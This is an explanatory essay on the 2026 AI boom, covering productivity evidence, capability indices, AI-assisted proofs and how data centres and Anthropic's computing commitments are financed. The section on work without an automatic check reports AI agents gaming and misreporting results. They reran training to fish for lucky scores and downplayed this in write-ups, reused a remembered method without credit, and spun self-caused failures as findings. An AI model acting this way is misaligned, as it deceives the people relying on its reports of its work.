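Building data centres adds to a country's output even if nobody ever uses them. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated this effect in November with the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. By the third quarter, investment in data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its pre-boom trend. Furman assumes that the United States imports three quarters of this extra investment, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. In the simulation, the building boom raises GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when Furman includes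 the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more.

These estimates leave out any productivity gain from using AI. Furman believes a small gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He also reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. One reason may be that the extra demand from AI pushes up interest rates, which makes other projects more expensive to finance and prevents some homes and factories from being built.

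American labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. Syverson (2026) doubts in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that AI alone started the pickup, because AI investment was still quite small then. Federal Reserve economists broadly agree. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the pickup probably has earlier causes. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity grew faster in industries that use AI more, but that this explains little of the national pickup.

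The economist Alex Imas is more optimistic. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he wrote in March that revised national data had begun to show gains from AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that he could find no "AI miracle". He tried to distinguish between what workers gain by having more equipment and what they gain by using it better. He found that the second part didn't explain the growth of 2024 and 2025 and had turned negative in 2026.

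In July, Furman estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity since 2019. With GDP at $32 trillion, that is worth about $160 billion a year. On the assumptions used earlier, the $700 billion of spending planned for 2026 needs about $252 billion a year in revenue. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies also sell abroad and GDP misses much of what people get from free chatbots. Still, customers' gains will have to grow considerably to support what the companies are building.

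### Why gains from new technologies come late

American manufacturing didn't see most of the productivity gains from electricity until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. Rinehart (2026) explained the delay in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, drawing on a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. Early factories had a large central engine that drove all the machines through belts, and their owners arranged the machines to suit the belts. Replacing the steam engine with an electric one changed little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and could put the machines in the order of the work, which often meant building a new factory.

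The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, applies it to AI. Suppose a company with 100 employees takes five of them off their usual work for a year to redesign how it handles orders. The company produces 5% less with the same staff, and its measured productivity falls because the statistics don't count the new process as an investment. If the redesign then raises output by 10%, measured productivity rises. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that the United States has reached the rising part of the curve.

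The J-curve is hard to test while productivity is flat, because a technology that never pays off also starts with costs. The gains could also come too late for the companies that bought the chips. If offices take 15 years to reorganize around AI, the servers bought in 2026 will have worn out long before the main gains arrive. But the delay can be shorter. The Chinese sellers gained within about two years, probably because the AI was built into software they already used.

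### How fast the models are improving

If slow reorganization is the main obstacle, better models will help customers only gradually. Marcus thinks the models themselves are the obstacle, so their rate of improvement matters. The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the results.

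In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, set by GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain would normally take about four months, but Fable 5.2 came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

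A single jump could be partly noise. Epoch AI's November 2025 score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is 154, with a margin of error from about 151.5 to 158.4. That range is wider than the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 154 to 174 over a full year is less likely to be noise, since it is well above the earlier trend.

Epoch also finds that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was mainly because OpenAI sped up, and that Anthropic sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, when it began training models on a large scale to reason step by step. In that case, the latest surge doesn't show that progress will keep getting faster.

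The index has no natural unit, so nobody can convert 20 points into hours saved or money earned. It also depends on tests that are easy to grade, and companies can tune their models to pass them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that measurement is also getting harder (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Pretraining loss is closer to the bet that Marcus criticizes. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an LLM learns to predict the next token in a text. If the model assigns the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Researchers average this loss over a test text, and a lower average means better predictions. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always assigned it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

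In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability the models typically gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

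Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which gives Marcus some support. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during the last two of those years and then applied two years of research all at once. If that is right, scaling hadn't stopped working, but the faster pace since then is partly catching up and probably won't last.

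Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows that this omission is large by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz adds that the test sample was small and that the models may not all divide text into tokens the same way. A model that predicts code better also won't necessarily be more truthful about other subjects.

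### Proofs that a computer can check

AI's most impressive results of 2026 were in mathematics. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with extensive help from AI, proved that this can happen with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, according to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (Terence Tao, 2026).

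Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. How much of the central idea came from people is therefore disputed, but the proof is sound because a computer has checked it.

Such a check makes an unreliable model far more useful. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a problem has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and a proof checker can find the good one at almost no cost. If a lawyer charging $300 an hour had to spend an hour checking each of 300 draft contracts, finding the good one would cost $90,000. A model that fails 99% of the time can therefore help solve a famous problem and still be useless to a law firm. The proof checker also applies the kind of explicit rules that Marcus wants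 to combine with neural networks.

Programming is closer to mathematics than most office work is, because programmers can test what a model writes. Tests miss some mistakes but catch many with little effort, which helps explain why coding tools have so many customers.

### Work without an automatic check

Research is harder to check than a proof. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported on a test in which AI agents had to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared the agents' results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had seen the paper describing that method. Each could use 3,000 hours of AI chip time.

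Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their notes show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

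Newer models fell short even though they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the human method from memory without saying so. Fable 5 failed to match the paper even when Epoch gave it the text. The test is demanding because the researchers chose a human idea that had already succeeded, and most people who try to invent a training technique fail too. It also covers only one technique. But the misleading write-ups would be a problem however hard the test was.

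*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarizes an earlier study in which agents also fell short. In each of two case studies, agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Epoch then tried models on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

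A score of 65% doesn't save 65% of the work, because someone still has to check and repair the result. If the errors are so plausible that finding them takes longer than doing the task by hand, the employer loses time. The full saving comes only when the result is good enough to use unchecked. Epoch has seen this with one task, making basic charts, which it now partly automates because Fable 5.1's first attempt is usually acceptable. Small improvements in a model therefore save almost no work until one of them takes a task past this point, when the saving can be large.

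### What is left of Marcus's technical argument

The progress of 2026 counts heavily against Marcus's 2024 prediction that a $100 billion LLM might do only slightly better than a far cheaper one and would stumble in unfamiliar situations. Models have improved faster than before on broad tests, and a system of AI agents has solved a problem that mathematicians had worked on for generations. Models are also improving at tasks that require many good decisions in a row. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best models won more than nine in ten games of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at its basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win.

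Marcus was right in his narrower criticism that next-token prediction would need to be supplemented with other methods. For nearly three years, OpenAI gained little from pretraining alone and made most of its progress through reinforcement learning. The best mathematical results also involved a way to check the answers. But the companies that added these methods kept LLMs at the centre of their systems.

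He has a weaker case when he blames unreliability for customers' poor returns. In the JPMorganChase data, young firms gained and firms at least eight years old didn't, although they could all buy the same models. Differences in how firms work, or in which firms choose AI, explain that better than the models' mistakes do. His statement that few customers saw major returns was fair in April, when nine in ten executives in the best survey reported no effect. Better evidence since then has shown that some small firms gain a great deal, but not that most firms do.

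Marcus's objection to confident falsehoods still applies to the newest models, and these errors reduce how much customers can save. Suppose an AI does 85 of 100 one-hour tasks correctly. If it reliably flags the 15 failures, an employee redoes those and the company saves 85 hours. If it marks all 100 as successes, an employee has to check every one. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 33 hours, plus 15 to redo the failures, so the company saves only 52. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the customer has reason to pay much less for it in the second.

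## Who pays for the building and who would bear the losses

If customers don't pay enough for AI, whoever financed the data centres takes the first losses. Until recently that mostly meant the hyperscalers' shareholders, because the companies paid for the data centres with cash from their other businesses. By Richter's figures, the four companies' operations brought in $555 billion in 2025, well above that year's capital spending. In the twelve months to September 2026, they had only $62 billion left after capital spending. They will need outside financing for part of what they plan to build next.

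### Bonds, leases and promises to buy

The four companies found some of the money by returning less to shareholders. Together with Oracle, they bought back $12.6 billion of their own shares in the last quarter of 2025, which Richter says was the least in any quarter since early 2018. In all of 2021, they bought back $149 billion.

Big Tech companies also borrowed, with Meta selling $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and Amazon $15 billion in November. *Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments* (Saran, 2026) reports that Alphabet's debt had grown from $16 billion to $100 billion by July 2026. At 5% interest, $100 billion costs $5 billion a year, which is less than two weeks of Alphabet's operating profit. Its lenders are therefore in little danger, even though heavy spending pushed its free cash flow below zero in the second quarter (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*).

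Borrowing could become harder as the programme grows. Storm cites a JPMorgan projection that the hyperscalers' cash and the market for highly rated bonds could probably cover the roughly $700 billion needed for data centres in 2026. By 2030, data centres would need more than $1.4 trillion a year, which is more than those sources can now supply.

Meta has already used a less direct method for a huge data centre in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the project and Meta owns 20%. A separate company called Beignet issued $27 billion of bonds to pay for it, so the debt doesn't appear on Meta's balance sheet. Meta rents the data centre, and its rent covers the interest. Meta still keeps most of the risk because, if it leaves, the owners sell the building and Meta makes up any shortfall on the bonds. For example, if bondholders were still owed $20 billion and the building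 sold for $12 billion, Meta would pay them $8 billion.

The largest sums are promises to buy things later. Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, up from $811 billion three months earlier (Chang, 2026, *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*). *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) breaks down the September total. About $802 billion is in contracts with more than a year to run, many of which reserve suppliers' production capacity as far ahead as 2032. Most of the rest is open purchase orders. Alphabet has to pay $213 billion of the total within a year.

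| At 30 September 2026 | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet begun | Amount counted where a contract can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924 billion | $131 billion | Maximum |
| Meta | $455 billion | $356 billion | Minimum |
| Amazon | $254 billion | $165 billion | Minimum |

These figures shouldn't be added together, because the companies count different things. Alphabet's is the highest partly because it includes the maximum the company could have to pay under its long-term contracts, while Amazon leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel. Some of the money will go to things other than AI, such as video rights. Microsoft's latest quarterly report gives no total.

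Amazon's commitments support Jassy's claim that it can stop buying servers if demand disappoints. It has firm agreements to buy $64 billion of property and equipment in 2027, less than a third of the $220 billion it planned to spend in 2026, although it would still owe rent on its new leases. Meta has less freedom to cut back. It must pay $121 billion in 2027 under contracts it can't cancel, and it has the largest future leases of the three companies but no large cloud business to fill the space.

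Alphabet has also promised to pay other companies' data centre rent if they default, and would then take over the site. Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*, reports that these guarantees grew from $16.9 billion in December 2025 to $48.0 billion in September. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, says they help Google sell its TPU chips because a landlord's bank will lend more readily when Google guarantees the tenant's rent. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, gives a wider total of $98.5 billion, which includes guarantees for power equipment.

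### When suppliers finance their customers

Besides guaranteeing rent, Nvidia invests directly in companies that buy its chips. In January 2026 it bought $2 billion of shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips). CoreWeave uses money from shareholders and much larger loans to buy Nvidia chips, which it rents to AI companies. Nvidia records the chips as sales, and its profits give it more money to invest in customers. Under an order initially worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia has also agreed to pay until April 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to anyone else.

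This is called circular financing, but usually only part of the money starts and ends with the same company. Suppose Nvidia invests $2 billion in a neocloud, lenders add $8 billion, and the neocloud spends all of it on chips that cost Nvidia $3 billion to make. Nvidia has paid out $5 billion and received $10 billion, so it is $5 billion ahead even if its shares in the neocloud become worthless. The lenders have $8 billion at risk, which they may have lent partly because Nvidia's investment made the neocloud look safer.

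Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and the sales are real because most buyers repay the loans from their wages. Such credit inflates demand when customers can't pay from their own revenue and independent lenders wouldn't lend them the rest. During the telecom boom, the equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend the network company Winstar up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's equipment. Winstar couldn't afford the equipment that Lucent had reported as sold, and it went bankrupt in 2001.

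In April 2026 Amazon committed another $25 billion to buying Anthropic shares, $5 billion of it upfront, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. That month Anthropic signed a contract to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, partly on computing that uses Amazon's own chips. Amazon's investment could pay for 23% of that minimum, or a little over two years of it, and Anthropic has to find the rest elsewhere.

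Most of the money can plausibly come from Anthropic's customers. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. The arrangement is therefore closer to ordinary vendor credit, at least while Anthropic's sales hold up. OpenAI is more worrying. Its latest quarterly operating loss was larger than its revenue, so it needs investors' money to pay its bills, and Microsoft is both one of its big shareholders and one of its main suppliers.

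A supplier can also take on risk without putting in cash, by guaranteeing debt. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $36 billion of debt for a company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes three layers of notes, of $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion. Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google, guarantees $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips had lost most of their value, Broadcom would bear much of the loss, after having profited from making the chips.

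### How much depends on Anthropic

Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal 19% of the AWS backlog. OpenAI has also committed over $100 billion to AWS. If nearly all of both sums is still unpaid, the two companies account for more than a third of the backlog. Anthropic also owes Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by June 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Google minimum equals about a fifth of Google Cloud's backlog.

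Reports of Anthropic's total commitments differ widely because they count different things. Tully adds up seven contracts in the October prospectus and gets $630 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure in its title. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases.

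Other reports put the total at about $800 billion. Most of the gap between that and Tully's $630 billion may come from an additional $125–150 billion of TPU computing that Anthropic expects to buy from Google in 2028–2031 but leaves out of its table of obligations. Adding this to Tully's figure gives $755–780 billion.

Later versions of the prospectus give a broader total that covers all of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations. This total was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If it also leaves out the extra Google computing, the full amount is over $1 trillion.

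By Tully's count, Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion. The firmest commitments are the $276 billion it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel with Microsoft only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver capacity. Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The SpaceX payments from October 2026 onward total $40 billion, of which Anthropic is firmly committed to less than $4 billion. No one has published how much of the $900.9 billion is non-cancellable.

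Anthropic doesn't have to pay most of this soon. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares to the public. It expects to incur $452 billion of the total by the end of 2030, so its costs would average about $117 billion a year after the first year. If computing continues to take 58% of its revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic will need sales of about $200 billion a year to cover them, three times its present rate.

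Anthropic's customers have promised far less. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. In June, customers had signed contracts for only $10.8 billion of future services. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The adjusted profit in earlier press reports therefore becomes a loss when all costs are included.

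Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged the danger in December 2025. He said the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much customers will want, and that it plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are sound, growth has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being slower than planned. The forecasts could also be too optimistic. Slower growth would hurt Amazon, Google and Microsoft at the same time.

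### November 2026

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after leading the company for 33 years. Scribner (2026), in *What we know about Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO*, reports that Nvidia's shares plunged and that Kress, its finance chief, took over temporarily. She had often pushed back against Huang's riskier AI bets, according to CNA's *Who is Colette Kress, the interim CEO replacing Jensen Huang at Nvidia* (2026), so investors had reason to expect Nvidia to invest less in its customers.

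On 13 November Marcus wrote that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, Oracle's 35% and CoreWeave's 54%. He thought several neoclouds would be in trouble if Nvidia stopped acting as "everybody's banker".

Marcus's main example was Nscale, a British neocloud backed by Nvidia that was planning a $35 billion stock-market listing. Microsoft, one of its major customers, had cancelled a British project in October, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty* (Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft then turned down an option to rent more capacity in Texas. The head of Aker, an important Nscale investor, called the loss a "minor contract" in *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (Tech.eu, 2026). But on the evening of 12 November, CNBC interrupted an interview with Marcus to report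 that Nscale had overcommitted itself.

Nscale had a large backlog, but The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* pointed out that it had yet to build many of the data centres it needed. A neocloud in that position must raise money before it can earn the revenue its customers have promised. If investors lose confidence, it can fail even if its customers still want the computing.

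On 16 November Marcus wrote that the bubble seemed to have "finally popped". He blamed Nvidia's expected retreat from financing and the model makers' lack of lasting advantages over competitors, and said the results of the US midterm elections had probably contributed. He doubted that Anthropic could justify the valuation it hoped for.

Nvidia reported the next day that its revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, and that its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Companies were clearly still building quickly, but the results don't show whether they will earn back what they paid Nvidia. Part of that money also came from Nvidia's own investments.

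Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. Two days earlier, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had proposed 825 million shares at $70–78 each. The company and its existing shareholders sold 980 million at $83, raising about $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion.

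Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week, Thomas Terrats (2026) reports in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*. By 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to Forlini's article on OpenAI's slowing revenue. At that level Anthropic was worth nearly $2.2 trillion. Marcus had written on 13 November that the company would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion, almost exactly what the offer price implied. His announcement that the bubble had burst was premature for Anthropic, though on 23 November the economist Dean Baker still considered many AI shares to be in serious trouble.

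These prices are weak evidence about misallocation. Between late November and 4 December, Anthropic's value rose by at least $650 billion, nearly as much as the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. The usefulness of their data centres can't have changed that much in days. Nvidia's shares fell partly for reasons unrelated to data centres' returns, including the company's change of leadership. Oracle's shares had already fallen 58% from their peak by February, so Marcus's November figures imply that they recovered part of the loss in the spring before falling again.

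Share prices affect what companies can build. Anthropic can pay its computing bills more easily because investors bought its shares, and Nscale may have to cancel projects if investors won't buy its shares. A long fall in share prices would therefore slow construction, which would limit the waste if Marcus is right but stop useful projects if he is wrong.

### Shareholders, lenders and pension funds

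Who loses money on a bad investment depends on how it was financed. Suppose a neocloud spends $10 billion on a data centre, using $2 billion from shareholders and $8 billion in loans. Its main tenant then fails, and the data centre's value falls to $6 billion. The shareholders lose their entire $2 billion and the lenders lose another $2 billion. If Amazon had paid for the same data centre with its own cash, its shareholders would have borne the whole $4 billion loss.

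The neoclouds are therefore more likely than the hyperscalers to pass losses on to lenders. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* lists heavy debt among their risks. Their financial trouble could also hurt the hyperscalers, because Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and Alphabet has guaranteed other companies' leases. On 13 November Marcus shared a Bloomberg report that banks were selling AI loans and that some buyers of technology bonds were refusing to buy more. New borrowers would have to pay higher interest, so their data centres would have to earn a higher return.

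Many people share these risks without having chosen them. Seven large technology companies make up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, according to *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*. A pension fund with half its money in an S&P 500 index fund has about 17% of its assets in those companies, and would lose about 8% of its assets if their shares fell by half. In *The AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) also counts people with annuities among the innocent victims, because some insurers own both shares and debt in AI companies. He still thinks an early crash is better than a late one, because it stops money from going to the wrong places.

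Losses on shares can be much larger than losses on data centres. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households $20 trillion. Most of that would be a loss on paper, but people who feel poorer spend less, which could lead companies that have nothing to do with AI to cut jobs.

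### Electricity customers and taxpayers

Households can pay for data centres through their electricity bills. A utility that builds a power line for a data centre usually recovers the cost from its customers over decades. If the data centre closes after six years, the remaining customers may have to pay the rest. Bills can also rise before any data centre closes. PJM, a grid that serves all or part of 13 states, held three auctions between July 2024 and December 2025 to make sure enough power stations would be available. Its independent monitor attributed $23.1 billion of what customers would pay, nearly half the total, to existing and expected data centres.

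Contracts can shift more of this risk back to the technology companies. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Alphabet's long-term energy contracts generally include minimum payments and substantial termination fees. But a power line can last much longer than 12 years, and a bankrupt neocloud may not be able to pay its fees.

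Taxpayers already carry part of the cost. American companies can deduct the full cost of servers from their taxable profits in the year they start using them. At the federal tax rate of 21%, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers pays $21 billion less tax that year. The government gets much of that money back in later years if the servers earn good profits. If they earn nothing, taxpayers bear about a fifth of the loss, even without a bailout.

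### Bailouts and the financial system

At a Wall Street Journal event in November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said a federal "backstop" could help finance AI chips. A government guarantee would make loans cheaper, because taxpayers would repay the lenders if OpenAI couldn't. Friar withdrew the suggestion within hours and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres.

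Marcus had warned that taxpayers might end up paying for OpenAI's promises, and he returned to the point that week in *OpenAI probably can't make ends meet. That's where you come in*. He had reason to suspect this, because in October 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. On $100 billion of spending, that credit would cost taxpayers $35 billion. It would be a subsidy rather than a bailout, since successful companies would receive it as well as failing ones, but it would still move part of the risk to the public.

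David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place. That is a good reason not to rescue a model maker, because its models and customers could move to a competitor and another company could run its data centres. The argument is weaker if several companies fail together and damage the banks and insurers that lent to them.

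In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought an AI crash was unlikely to cause a financial crisis like that of 2008, mainly because the companies had borrowed relatively little. The Bank of England was more concerned about future borrowing. Its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that losses on those loans could threaten financial stability if share prices fell sharply.

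Since then the companies have moved in the direction the Bank described, as Alphabet's $100 billion of debt shows. The hyperscalers can still absorb very large losses, because their older businesses remain profitable. Lenders to neoclouds and to the separate companies that own chips and buildings pose more of a danger to the financial system. Outsiders can't easily tell how much those lenders would lose, because guarantees would shift some of the losses to Alphabet, Meta and Broadcom, and the rest would reach the public through loans that insurers and pension funds have bought.
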